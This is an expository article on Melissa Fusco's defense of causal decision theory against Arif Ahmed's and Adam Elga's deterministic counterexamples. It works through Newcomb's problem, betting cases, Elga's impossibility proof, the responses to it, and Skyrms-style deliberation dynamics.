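# Melissa Fusco's defense of causal decision theory against Arif Ahmed's deterministic counterexamples

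## Causal and evidential decision theory, and Ahmed's deterministic cases

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a theory of rational choice in which the value of an act depends on what the act would bring about. Melissa Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT against an argument that Arif Ahmed devised and Adam Elga turned into a general proof. The argument concerns people who believe that the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws, fixes what happens at every other time. According to Ahmed, following CDT leads such people to make plainly bad choices.

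### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists describe an agent by her credences (degrees of belief expressed as probabilities) and the value she assigns to each possible outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rational agent chooses an act with the highest expected utility.

The weights have to depend on the act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail the exam, and concludes that he should not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Philosophers disagree about which kind of connection between act and outcome he should have considered. On evidential decision theory (EDT), an act's value depends on how good the news of performing it would be,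 so the act need only be evidence for the outcome. CDT requires that the act causally promote the outcome.

For the student the two theories agree, because studying causes passing and is also a sign of it. They differ on a problem that the physicist William Newcomb formulated and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. Yesterday a highly reliable predictor forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that she would take that box alone.

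| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

EDT favours taking one box. Kment works out the figures in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* for an agent who is 99 percent confident, whichever act she considers, that the forecast was right. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

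The case for taking both boxes is a dominance argument. One act dominates another if it has a better outcome in every possible state of the world. The million is already in the box or it is not, and the agent cannot change that now. If it is there, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Kment gives a related argument, adapted from Nozick. If the agent could look inside the opaque box, she would take both boxes whatever she saw, so she already knows what her better-informed self would choose. The student's reasoning had the same form but failed because his act influenced which state he would be in, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem has no such influence. Causal decision theorists therefore take both boxes and regard this verdict as close to non-negotiable. Their opponents reply that people who take one box end up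 richer.

### Conditioning and imaging

Fusco writes the two theories as two formulas that differ in a single term. Let P be the agent's credences, let S range over the possible states of the world, and let V(AS) be the value of doing act A in state S. Evidential and causal expected utility are then:

EEU(A) = Σ_S P(S | A) · V(AS)

CEU(A) = Σ_S P_A(S) · V(AS)

Both formulas use the agent's credences on the supposition that she does A, but they use different kinds of supposition. In the evidential formula, she conditions on A. P(S | A) is P(AS) divided by P(A), which would be her new credence in S if she learned only that she had done A. The causal formula uses imaging, the kind of supposition that goes with bringing something about. Fusco illustrates the difference with a wristwatch. If someone of unknown wealth learns that she owns a Rolex and not a Timex, she has good evidence that she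 is rich, since typically only rich people buy Rolexes. So P(rich | Rolex) is higher than P(rich). But buying a Rolex would make her poorer, because it costs far more than a Timex. So P_Rolex(rich), the credence given by imaging, is lower than P(rich).

Philosophers have proposed several formal accounts of imaging, and Fusco says it is an open question whether they are all equivalent. She relies on only one feature, which she calls the Constraint on Imaging: if the agent is certain that A does not causally affect S, then P_A(S) = P(S). This constraint is enough to apply CDT to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent has credence p that the million is in the box. She is certain that her choice does not affect the contents, so she uses p to evaluate both acts. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

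### Betting on the Past

In *Causal Decision Theory is false* (2010), an early version of an article he published in 2014, Ahmed imagines that Billy has a slip of paper in his pocket with a proposition Q written on it. Suzie must choose between two bets on Q. Bet 1 is at 10:1 for a stake of $1, and Bet 2 is at 1:10 for a stake of $10.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
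| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Before she chooses, Billy tells her that Q is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

In Ahmed's more precise version of the story, Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. She is a soft determinist, meaning she believes that the past and the laws determine what she does, but that she still acts freely, at least in the sense that a decision theory should apply to her choice. Q is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, given the actual laws, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand.

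Bet 1 dominates Bet 2. If Q is true, Suzie gets $10 from Bet 1 and $1 from Bet 2; if Q is false, she loses $1 with Bet 1 and $10 with Bet 2. She is certain that nothing she does now affects the state of the world 10 million years before Christ, so by the Constraint on Imaging her credence in Q, say q, is the same whether she supposes that she takes Bet 1 or Bet 2. The causal expected utility of Bet 1 is therefore 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1, and that of Bet 2 is q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10, so Bet 1 is better by $9 for every value of q.

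Yet Suzie can see in advance that she will lose money if she takes Bet 1. If she raises her hand, the past determined that she would raise it, so Q is false and she loses $1. If she lowers her hand, the past determined that, so Q is true and she wins $1. The two $10 outcomes in the table never occur. EDT favours Bet 2 because P(Q | Bet 1) is 0 and P(Q | Bet 2) is 1. Ahmed adds that a bookie could take a dollar from every hand-raiser as often as they cared to play. Kment agrees, and compares Bet 1 to betting that one is not taking that very bet.

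A defender of CDT might strike the two $10 entries from the table, arguing that a determinist knows they are impossible. CDT would then favour Bet 2 as well. Ahmed answers that CDT does not allow this. Suzie has some credence in Q before she decides. Because she cannot affect Q, CDT requires her to keep the same credence when she supposes that she takes Bet 1, so she must give weight to the possibility of winning $10.

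Another defence is to give up soft determinism and say that CDT does not apply to people who think the past determines their acts. Ahmed replies with a case that does not assume determinism. Suppose that the laws are only probabilistic, and that a fact R about the distant past is so related to Suzie's act that she should be 20 percent confident that R holds if and only if she raises her hand. Raising her hand pays $3 if R is true and costs $1 if it is false, while lowering it pays $1 if R is true and costs $3 if it is false. Raising still dominates. But raising is a 3:1 bet on something with a probability of 20 percent, so it loses 20 cents on average, whereas lowering gains 20 cents on average. A causal decision theorist who extends the defence to this case has to say that evidence for either deterministic laws or probabilistic laws of this kind is evidence that CDT does not apply to people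 like us.

### Betting on the Laws

The second case comes from Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013), though Fusco uses the version in Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2021). Let D be the proposition that a particular set of deterministic laws is true. Elga's example is a deterministic formulation of Newtonian mechanics. The agent's evidence favours D, and she is confident that D is true. She can endorse D by raising her hand (A1) or deny it by not raising her hand (A2), and she cares only about endorsing truths and denying falsehoods.

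| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| A1: raise hand | 1 | 0 |
| A2: do not raise hand | 0 | 1 |

It seems obvious that she should raise her hand. One would expect CDT to recommend this too, because she is certain that her hand does not influence the laws of nature. If supposing either act leaves her credence in D unchanged, endorsing D is worth P(D) and denying it is worth 1 − P(D), and endorsing it is worth more.

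But she has no influence on the past either. Wolfgang Schwarz explains the conflict in a 2014 blog post, *Decision-making under determinism*. A person controls neither the laws nor the distant past, yet if the laws are deterministic, the two together entail what she does. She cannot hold both fixed and still suppose that she acts otherwise.

Many causal decision theorists understand the causal kind of supposition through counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if the agent were to do A. An example in McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* shows why they need to choose the right sort of counterfactual. Fred stands at the edge of a high roof with no net below, then steps back. One observer says that if Fred had jumped, he would have died. Another, who knows that Fred is not suicidal, replies that he would have jumped only if there had been a net, and so would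 have lived. The second observer reasons backwards from the jump to a different past, and this doesn't show what jumping would cause. The standard account, due to David Lewis, therefore holds that the relevant possible world in which a person acts differently matches the actual world until shortly before the act. Then a small "miracle" occurs, a local violation of the actual laws that is just enough to produce the different act.

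This account holds the past fixed and lets the laws vary. Suppose that the agent would win the bet on D if she endorsed D by raising her hand. Then D is true in the nearest world in which she raises her hand, and D and the past of that world together entail that she raises it. The nearest world in which she does not raise her hand has the same past, so D must be false there, and her denial of D is correct. Whenever she would win by endorsing D, then, she would also win by denying it. Her credence that A2 would win is therefore at least as high as her credence that A1 would win, and CDT at least permits her to deny D. If she gives any credence to the possibility that D would be false whatever she did, CDT requires her to deny it.

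Suppose an agent has credence 0.95 in D and thinks she is equally likely to raise her hand or not, whether or not D is true. Endorsing would win only if D is true and she actually raises her hand, which has probability 0.475. Denying would also win in all of those cases, as well as in the remaining 5 percent in which D is false (assuming that D would still have been false had she acted differently), so its probability of winning is 0.525. On the supposition that she raises her hand, her credence in D drops from 0.95 to 0.475, although she is certain that raising it does not affect the laws. The miracles account thus satisfies the Constraint on Imaging for the past but violates it for D.

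Schwarz imagines a colleague asking such a person why she denied a theory she believes. She would have to answer that, since she was in fact denying the theory, it would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she was bound to assert something false either way. McNamara, himself a causal decision theorist, thinks no plausible decision theory ever permits a bet against something the agent is almost certain of and believes is beyond her control. Ahmed goes further, arguing that CDT here violates the principles that motivated it. The theory's appeal lay in the thought that agents should not choose as if they could influence what they cannot.

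### Ahmed's conclusion

Ahmed concludes that CDT is false because it evaluates acts over the wrong range of possibilities. Suppose a reliable oracle says Federer will win 95 percent of his future matches against Nadal, but Nadal will win all those on clay. Someone about to bet on a clay-court match should ignore the first prediction, because the second concerns a narrower and more relevant class. But in Betting on the Past, CDT ranks the bets by how well they do across nearby, merely possible worlds, most of which contain a miracle. In the actual world, where Suzie is certain there are no miracles, Bet 2 wins and Bet 1 loses.

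Ahmed connects this with a different picture of choice, which he develops in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* after presenting the two cases. He thinks a deliberating agent should see herself as choosing between roads that were separate all along, although it is natural to think of a decision as a fork in a road, with one past and several possible futures. The worlds open to Suzie differ in their pasts as well as their futures, though the pasts usually differ only in microscopic details that nobody cares about. In Betting on the Past she has money on those details, so they matter to her. By lowering her hand she makes actual a world in which Q was true from the start. She does not cause Q to be true, and on Ahmed's view she does not need to.

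### Schwarz's objections

A causal decision theorist has to answer both of Ahmed's cases only if both are sound. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a later post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz accepts the intuition about the laws and rejects the one about the past.

Part of his complaint is about how Billy finds out who has won. Since nobody can inspect the state of the world on a day 10 million years before Christ, the obvious method, which Schwarz says Ahmed suggests, is to watch Suzie's hand. If she lowers it, Q must have been true. But then her winnings depend on her hand, not on the remote past. Suppose she raises it and loses $1. Had she lowered it, Billy would have paid her $1 rather than charged her the $10 in the table. She has complete control over her hand, so CDT also recommends Bet 2. The objection also applies to Ahmed's bookie if the bookie collects by watching hands.

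Q itself has a similar problem. In Billy's first version, Q is the proposition that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, which implies that she does take Bet 2. She can therefore make Q false by taking Bet 1, so CDT has no reason to treat it as fixed. Ahmed's more careful wording, which refers to the laws that actually hold, is meant to prevent this by making Q a claim about the distant past alone. Schwarz replies that sentences about how things actually are have two readings. In the first sense, "Everything is just as it actually is" sounds trivially true, and anyone can safely bet on it. In the second, it describes one particular world and would have been false if the bettor had chosen differently. The natural reading of Billy's offer takes Q in the first sense, in which Suzie can still make it false, but the dominance argument needs the second.

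Schwarz then simplifies the case by removing the bookie. The agent strongly prefers that the world was long ago in a state that, together with a specified set of laws, entails that she will lower her hand. She also mildly enjoys raising her hand. He argues that the case now looks like Newcomb's problem, because the ancient state amounts to a prediction that she will lower her hand. Fusco also uses this comparison. It would be good news if the prediction had been made, but the agent cannot affect whether it was, so she may as well do what she enjoys. Schwarz reports that his intuitions here are weak but favour raising the hand.

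Ahmed anticipated the comparison with Newcomb's problem. His main reply was that opinion on Newcomb's problem is divided, whereas everyone he had tried the bets on, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the people he asked were considering a wager between two parties, and anyone who pictured Billy watching Suzie's hand was judging a case in which CDT also recommends Bet 2. Many of the causal decision theorists may have been right to insist, as Ahmed says they did, that their theory did not recommend Bet 1. The objection doesn't affect his other reply, that Newcomb's predictor is science fiction while soft determinists are common. But that reply shows only that his case is less far-fetched than Newcomb's, not that Bet 2 is the right choice in it.

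None of this helps with Betting on the Laws. In that case the agent wins or loses depending on whether D is true, and no one can tell that from her hand. Newcomb's problem also has no parallel that would make it more acceptable to propose that she deny a theory she firmly believes. Schwarz calls this case the real challenge. Elga's proof pairs it with Newcomb on the Past, a variant of Ahmed's other case with payoffs explicitly modeled on Newcomb's.

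## Elga's proof and the ways to resist it

In Newcomb on the Past, the agent has the same credences and the same two acts available as in Betting on the Laws, but her preferences differ. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. The truth of H is worth a large amount, M, to her, and not raising her hand is worth a small amount, T. If M is $1,000,000 and T is $1,000, the payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the truth of H replacing the presence of the million in the opaque box.

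| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| A1: raise hand | M | 0 |
| A2: do not raise hand | M + T | T |

Like Schwarz's simplified version of Betting on the Past, the case has no bookie and refers to one specified set of laws, so it avoids the difficulties he found in Ahmed's original. The agent is certain that she cannot affect the state of the world in 1900, and keeping her hand down gets her T more whether H is true or false. The argument for taking both boxes therefore supports A2 equally well.

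### The proof

Elga shows that three claims cannot all be true. Bet is the claim that situations like Betting on the Laws are possible and that the agent should choose A1 in all of them. Two-box is the claim that situations like Newcomb on the Past are possible and that the agent should choose A2 in all of them. Suppositional is the claim that some theory that values acts by a supposition function gives the right answer in every case of both kinds.

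A supposition function is any rule that turns the agent's credences P into new credences P_A in which act A has probability 1. Conditioning and imaging both qualify, so the proof covers EDT and the standard versions of CDT. It also covers theories nobody has yet formulated. Ahmed had argued against versions of CDT one at a time, which Elga likens to whack-a-mole. So a causal decision theorist could still hope that the next version would avoid his objections.

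The rule takes only credences and an act as inputs, not prizes. Since the agent starts with the same credences in both problems, she also has the same suppositional credences in both:

| | H and D | H and not-D | not-H and D | not-H and not-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_A1 | a | b | 0 | c |
| P_A2 | 0 | d | e | f |

The two zeros follow from the definition of H. If H and D are both true, the past and the laws entail that she raises her hand, so A2 together with H and D is a contradiction. If D is true and she does raise her hand, then the state of the world in 1900 and D together entailed that she would, so H is true. A1 together with not-H and D is therefore also a contradiction. Each row adds up to 1.

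In Betting on the Laws, A1 wins if D is true, which has probability a on the supposition of A1. A2 wins if D is false, which has probability d + f on the supposition of A2. Bet therefore requires that

d + f < a.

In Newcomb on the Past, A1 is worth M(a + b), and A2 is worth Md + T, because the agent gets T in any case. Two-box requires the second figure to be larger, so a + b − d < T/M. This has to hold however small T is in comparison with M, so a + b − d cannot be positive, and

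a ≤ d − b.

It follows that d + f < d − b, so f + b < 0. This is impossible because f and b are probabilities, which can't be negative.

The proof requires Two-box to hold for prizes of every size. For one fixed pair of prizes, a theory could give both verdicts if b and f were tiny and a barely exceeded d. This doesn't help a causal decision theorist much, because the dominance argument for two-boxing does not depend on the size of the prizes.

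For example, let a = 0.90, b = 0.05, c = 0.05, d = 0.05, e = 0.90 and f = 0.05. An agent gets these figures by conditioning if she is 90 percent confident in D whichever act she considers and thinks H is as likely as not if D is false. In Betting on the Laws she endorses D, by 0.90 to 0.10. In Newcomb on the Past, with prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, raising her hand is worth 0.95 × $1,000,000, or $950,000. Not raising it is worth 0.05 × $1,001,000 plus 0.95 × $1,000, or $51,000. So she satisfies Bet and violates Two-box.

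The miracles account has the opposite result. Suppose that the earlier agent, who has credence 0.95 in D and whom the account led to deny D in Betting on the Laws, also thinks that H is 50% likely if D is false. Her credence in H is then one half whichever act she supposes she performs. So in Newcomb on the Past she keeps her hand down, which has an expected value of $501,000, compared with $500,000 for raising it. She therefore satisfies Two-box and violates Bet.

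The Constraint on Imaging requires that supposing either act leave the agent's credences in both H and D unchanged. Elga proves that no supposition function can do this if P(D) is more than 1/2. On the supposition of A1, D can be true only if H is, so P(D) cannot be greater than P(H). On the supposition of A2, D and H cannot both be true, so P(D) and P(H) cannot add up to more than 1. Both conditions hold only if P(D) is at most 1/2. Dividing the possibilities into different states does not avoid the result, because any division that CDT could use yields a supposition function to which the proof also applies.

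### Rejecting Two-box

Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds all three claims attractive and does not choose which to give up. The choice is easiest for evidential decision theorists, who already take one box in Newcomb's problem and so can reject Two-box without changing their view.

A causal decision theorist can also reject it by changing the counterfactuals she uses. Dorr's *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016) argues that if someone in a deterministic world had acted differently, the laws would have been the same and the past would have been different all along, though only in microscopic respects. On this account, the agent's act makes no difference to D, so she endorses D in Betting on the Laws. But H varies with her act, so she raises her hand in Newcomb on the Past.

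Dorr supports this priority of laws over the past with two examples. Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a true, deterministic law. On the miracles account, if someone had put a glass of water on his lectern, his life's work would have been an error, which is hard to believe. Lavinia has spent her career defending the claim that the early history of the universe, together with the laws, entails that there is no glass on her lectern during a certain debate. On Dorr's account, a glass of water there would have made her life's work an error. This is easier to accept, because she chose to stake her career on whether a glass would be there. Elga suggests that a defender of this approach could likewise tolerate an odd verdict about the agent in Newcomb on the Past, because her values are so eccentric.

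Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, object that the same problem arises for the past as for the laws. A scientist convinced of determinism is almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state, and she must either affirm or deny that it was. If the past would have been different had she acted differently, she would do no worse by denying it, so on Dorr's account of counterfactuals she may bet against something she is nearly sure of. Dorr points out that a description of the early universe precise enough to entail a present-day act would be far too complex for a human to formulate. The scientist's case is therefore far-fetched, but causal decision theorists can hardly dismiss it for that reason, since Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too.

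Kment instead restricts the possibilities the agent considers. When she evaluates an act, she should assume that it is compatible with the laws and with everything else her decision does not causally affect. Suppose she has credence 0.90 in D, has credence 0.5 in H whether or not D is true, and is certain that the past and the laws leave both acts possible if D is false. To evaluate A1, she sets aside the possibility that D is true and the past determines A2, which has probability 0.45. D accounts for 0.45 of the remaining 0.55, so her credence in D becomes about 0.82 and her credence in H about 0.91. When she evaluates A2, her credence in D is again about 0.82, but her credence in H is about 0.09. She therefore endorses D by 0.82 to 0.18, and in Newcomb on the Past she raises her hand, because the expected payoff is about $909,000 if she does and $92,000 if she doesn't.

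Kment's rule agrees with EDT when the agent is certain that the past and the laws determine her act, and with CDT when she is certain that they do not. Determinism therefore also matters in Newcomb's original problem. Suppose an agent thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, and is 99 percent confident in the predictor. If she is certain that the past and the laws give one of her acts a 99.99 percent chance but determine neither, taking both boxes is worth $501,000 and taking one is worth $500,000. If she becomes certain that they determine her act, taking both is worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $990,000. Kment replies that the credences behind these figures change just as abruptly. Assuming that she could take one box gives her no information when she is certain that her act is undetermined, but is equivalent to learning that she will take one box when she is certain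 that it is determined. This explains the jump, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that she should make the assumption at all.

The rule also conflicts with Bet in some cases. Suppose the agent gives 60 percent to D being true and the past determining that she denies it, 10 percent to D being true and the past determining that she endorses it, and 30 percent to the laws being indeterministic and D false. To evaluate endorsing D, she sets aside the 60 percent. D then has 10 of the remaining 40, so endorsing it has a one-in-four chance of winning. To evaluate denying D, she sets aside the 10 percent. Not-D then has 30 of the remaining 90, so denying D has a one-in-three chance. The rule therefore favors denying D even though she is 70 percent confident that it is true. Kment accepts this verdict and thinks it plausible on reflection.

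Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, stay closer to CDT. In their example, Simone is 99 percent confident in a proposition about the past, and can bet on it to win a car or lose $10. She also knows that this proposition and the laws of nature together determine that she will not bet. CDT recommends betting because her credence is high, although she can win only if she breaks a law of nature. Under their selective CDT, she ignores any outcome that she knows would involve breaking a law, rescales her remaining credences to add up to 1, and then calculates as before. Betting is now worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0, so she should refuse. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, no outcome is ignored, so selective CDT still recommends taking both boxes.

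In Newcomb on the Past, an agent who is certain of D ignores the outcome in which she raises her hand and H is false, and the one in which she keeps it down and H is true. That leaves M for A1 and T for A2, so she raises her hand. If she is only 99 percent confident in D, her choice depends on how sure she has to be before she may ignore an outcome. Sandgren and Williamson consider certainty, high confidence and knowledge as possible standards, but do not choose one. If the standard is certainty, even a tiny doubt about D reverses her choice.

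Kment has a counterexample to the selective theory. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 40 percent chance of heads. Raising a hand wins $1 if the past determined that the agent would not raise it, or if the coin landed heads. Not raising it wins $1 if the past determined that she would not raise it and the coin landed tails. A determinist knows that if she raises her hand she wins only on heads, and if she doesn't she wins only on tails, the likelier result, so she should keep it down. But each act is compatible with both winning and losing, so selective CDT ignores no outcomes and recommends raising the hand. Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, grants that the selective theory avoids Ahmed's counterexamples and allows for deliberation under determinism, but doubts that it recommends two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem,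 which was the reason for having CDT.

### Rejecting Bet

The miracles account already conflicts with Bet, so anyone who keeps that account needs to explain why the agent may deny a theory she believes. One explanation starts from the Humean view that laws are just an efficient summary of everything that happens. The agent's actions are part of what happens, so she may have some influence over the laws. Elga reports that Adam Bales has expressed sympathy with this idea. Another option, based on work by Christopher Hitchcock, is to replace causal influence with counterfactual dependence. The agent then has the relevant kind of influence over the laws even if she does not cause them to be what they are.

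Both explanations have serious drawbacks. By stipulation, the agent is certain she has no causal influence on D, so the Humean has to say that she is mistaken or that the case is impossible. Hitchcock's option gives up CDT in the strict sense. On either explanation, the agent still denies something she is confident is true, even though all she wants is to speak truly.

### Denying that the cases are decisions

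James Joyce, reviewing Ahmed's book in 2016, denied that CDT's dominance reasoning applies to Betting on the Past. He argued that if each state in the description of a problem allows only one act, then someone who deliberates about it is only finding out what she will do. Ordinary choices are still decisions, because people do not need to describe them that way. Someone wondering whether to carry an umbrella can consider rain and no rain, and leave out what the laws of nature determine she will do. Newcomb on the Past can be treated the same way as Betting on the Past, which would make Two-box false because the case would involve no decision.

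Sandgren and Williamson ask why a choice should stop being a choice because the agent cares about a deterministic proposition. They also describe a case with three acts and three possible states, where each state rules out a different act and leaves the other two possible. The first act pays $100 in the state that rules it out and nothing in the others. Each of the other two acts pays $10 in both of the states that allow it. The agent has a real choice in every state, even by Joyce's standard. But if she is confident enough of the state that rules out the first act, CDT recommends that act, although she could never collect the $100.

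Joyce also says that an agent who is highly confident of determinism, but not certain, should evaluate her acts on the assumption that it is false. Kment applies this advice to a wager. A bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false, while a bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and gains $1 if it is false. On Joyce's reasoning, someone nearly certain of determinism should bet on indeterminism, risking $1,000,000 to gain $1, which is a worse result than the one Joyce set out to avoid.

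### Rejecting Suppositional

Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory satisfies both Bet and Two-box. It scores an act in each state by comparing its outcome with a benchmark based on what the available acts would yield in that state, and then averages the scores using credences conditional on the act. An act's value therefore depends partly on the other available acts, which no supposition function allows. Elga and Kment both cite Robert Bassett's apparent counterexamples to the theory.

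A more radical response is to replace the two zeros in the table. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz had already wondered whether decision theorists should stop evaluating options by considering possible situations in which the agent chooses them. Williamson and Sandgren develop a similar idea using impossible worlds, which they take from Daniel Nolan's work on counterfactuals. The nearest world in which the agent acts otherwise can then have the actual past and the actual laws, even though these entail that she does not. Both rows can repeat her present credences, so she endorses D and keeps her hand down.

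But this makes the laws and the past too independent of her act. Suppose a physicist tells her that D, if true, determines that she will not endorse D. She would then be wrong to endorse it whatever the laws are. CDT with impossible worlds still recommends endorsing it, because her credence in D is as high as before. Williamson and Sandgren therefore suggest adding the selective rule. With that rule, an agent who is certain of D raises her hand in Newcomb on the Past, so the combined theory also fails to satisfy Two-box.

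Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (2023) also proposes a semantics on which neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different. Schwarz explains why he is not convinced in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*.

Elga mentions one more possibility, which Chris Meacham and Chris Register suggested to him without endorsing it. The agent could use different supposition functions in different problems, keeping the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she cares about the past. The six letters in the table would then stand for different numbers in the two problems, and the inequalities could not be combined. Elga worries that someone has to state the rule that matches supposition functions to problems, and it is not obvious what that rule should be when the agent has a stake in both H and D.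 McNamara has since defended a context-dependent theory of his own.

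## Fusco's reply: the prizes can change the credences

Elga's proof requires the agent to evaluate her acts with the same credences in both problems. Unlike Meacham and Register, Fusco uses the same kind of supposition, imaging, in both problems and changes the credences that go into it. Her agent starts both problems with the same prior, but the prizes differ, and learning them can change her opinion about what she will do. If she also treats her own acts as evidence about the past, her opinion about the past changes too. She may then have different credences in the two problems by the time she acts, in which case the inequalities in the proof cannot be combined.

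### Laws as predictors

The agent in Elga's problems is confident, but not certain, that D is true. She also has no idea whether D, if true, entails that she will raise her hand, because working that out would take an impossibly detailed description of the past. To separate these two uncertainties, Fusco adds a predictor to the story, who uses the true laws, whatever they are, to forecast the agent's choice. Since the agent is confident that the laws are D, she is confident that the forecast is the one that follows from D. If D is true, H amounts to the proposition that the predictor forecast A1.

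The agent trusts this predictor whichever act she performs. For every act A,

P(the predictor forecast A | A) = 1 − δ,

where δ is very small. Fusco mostly sets it at zero. The words "for every act" exclude a weaker kind of trust. Robert Stalnaker has recalled that, when he first heard of Newcomb's problem, he thought a predictor could easily be right 90 percent of the time by forecasting that everyone would take both boxes. Someone who trusts the predictor for that reason should expect an error if she finds herself taking one box. Fusco's agent would conclude that the predictor saw it coming. So as she grows more confident that she will perform an act, she also grows more confident that the predictor forecast it.

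Fusco often replaces the laws with Dolly, the agent's former band-camp roommate, who predicts the agent's choices with astonishing accuracy. Being confident but not certain of D is then like being confident but not certain that the predictor behind the curtain is Dolly.

### Death in Damascus

Fusco's reply relies on decision dependence, which causal decision theorists have discussed since Allan Gibbard and William Harper described Death in Damascus in 1978. In Fusco's version, a traveler in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo learns that Death is coming for her. Death will go to the city named in his appointment book, which he wrote weeks ago from reliable predictions. She is practically certain that the book names the city she will go to, and certain that she cannot affect its contents. She values surviving at 10 and dying at 0.

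At first her credence is 0.6 that the book says Damascus and 0.4 that it says Aleppo. By the Constraint on Imaging, she uses these credences to evaluate both trips. She survives in Damascus only if the book says Aleppo, so going to Damascus is worth 0.4 × 10, or 4. Going to Aleppo is worth 6.

She therefore sets out for Aleppo, which makes her more confident that she will end up there, though not yet certain. The usual rule for such partial changes of opinion is Jeffrey conditioning, named after Richard Jeffrey. If experience directly changes her credences in a set of mutually exclusive alternatives E that cover every possibility, her new credence in any proposition X is

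P_new(X) = Σ_E P_new(E) · P(X | E).

Suppose her credence that she will go to Aleppo rises to 0.7. Her credence that the book says Aleppo then becomes 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Aleppo is now worth 3 and Damascus 7. If she turns round, the values will start to move back. Each trip is worth 10 times her credence that she will not take it, so wherever she arrives, she will be sure that the other city would have been better. Fusco calls cases like this "nasty".

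The traveler always calculates as CDT requires. She evaluates the trip to Aleppo by supposing that she goes, which leaves her credences about the book unchanged. When she notices that she really is on her way there, she treats this like any other evidence. The conditional probabilities that CDT excludes from the evaluation of acts therefore still affect her calculations, because she uses them to revise her beliefs.

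Fusco admits that this conflicts with the Humean view that people's beliefs are independent of what they value, but she considers it a modest exception. The prizes affect the agent's beliefs about the world only through her beliefs about what she will do. It seems harmless for prizes to affect those beliefs, since someone who hears that a shop has halved its prices has some reason to think she will go there.

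### Two problems in New Jersey

Fusco needs a case in which each choice supports itself, unlike Death in Damascus, where each choice undermines itself. She builds one called Nice Choices in New Jersey. The agent lives in Hoboken and can either stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. For years Dolly has left the agent $10 a month under a table at the Dunkin' Donuts in Hoboken, and the agent has always gone there to collect it. Today the agent learns that Dolly decides where to leave the money by predicting where the agent will go. If Dolly predicts Hoboken, she leaves $10 there, and if she predicts Secaucus, she leaves $15 there.

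| | Hoboken predicted | Secaucus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $10 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $0 | $15 |

Because of her habits, the agent starts with a credence of 0.25 that she will go to Secaucus, and so 0.25 that Dolly predicted it. Staying is worth 0.75 × $10, or $7.50, and going is worth 0.25 × $15, or $3.75. The options are equal, at $6 each, when her credence in going is 0.4, and going is better when it is higher. Whichever she does, she will end up certain that she did better than she would have by choosing the other option.

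In Newcomb in New Jersey, a second, wealthier predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if she predicted that the agent would go to Hoboken, and nothing if she predicted Secaucus. The predictor has also left $5 in a transparent box in Secaucus, which the agent gets only by going there.

| | Hoboken predicted | Secaucus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Hoboken | $20 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $5 |

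At the same credence of 0.25, staying is worth $15 and going is worth $20. Both figures fall as the agent becomes more confident that she will go, since she then expects less in her account. But going is always worth $5 more, so no change in her credences can make staying worth more.

Fusco uses the account of deliberation in Brian Skyrms's 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* to say where the agent's credences should end up. Skyrms's deliberator compares each act's expected utility with the status quo, the average of the acts' expected utilities weighted by her credences that she will perform them. She becomes a little more confident that she will perform acts that are better than the status quo, and a little less confident that she will perform acts that are worse. She then adjusts her other credences by Jeffrey conditioning, recalculates the expected utilities and repeats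 the process until nothing changes.

One of Skyrms's rules, borrowed from evolutionary biology, multiplies the credence in each act by the ratio of its expected utility to that of the status quo. In Nice Choices the status quo is worth 0.75 × $7.50 + 0.25 × $3.75, or about $6.56, so the credence in going to Secaucus drops from 0.25 to about 0.14. Staying is now worth about $8.57 and going about $2.14, so the next round lowers the credence to 0.04, and it keeps falling towards zero. In Newcomb in New Jersey the status quo is worth $16.25, and the credence in going rises from 0.25 to about 0.31, then to about 0.38, and approaches 1. From the same prior, the agent becomes practically certain of staying in Nice Choices and of going in Newcomb in New Jersey. The other rules that Fusco takes from Skyrms also lower the credence in Secaucus in Nice Choices.

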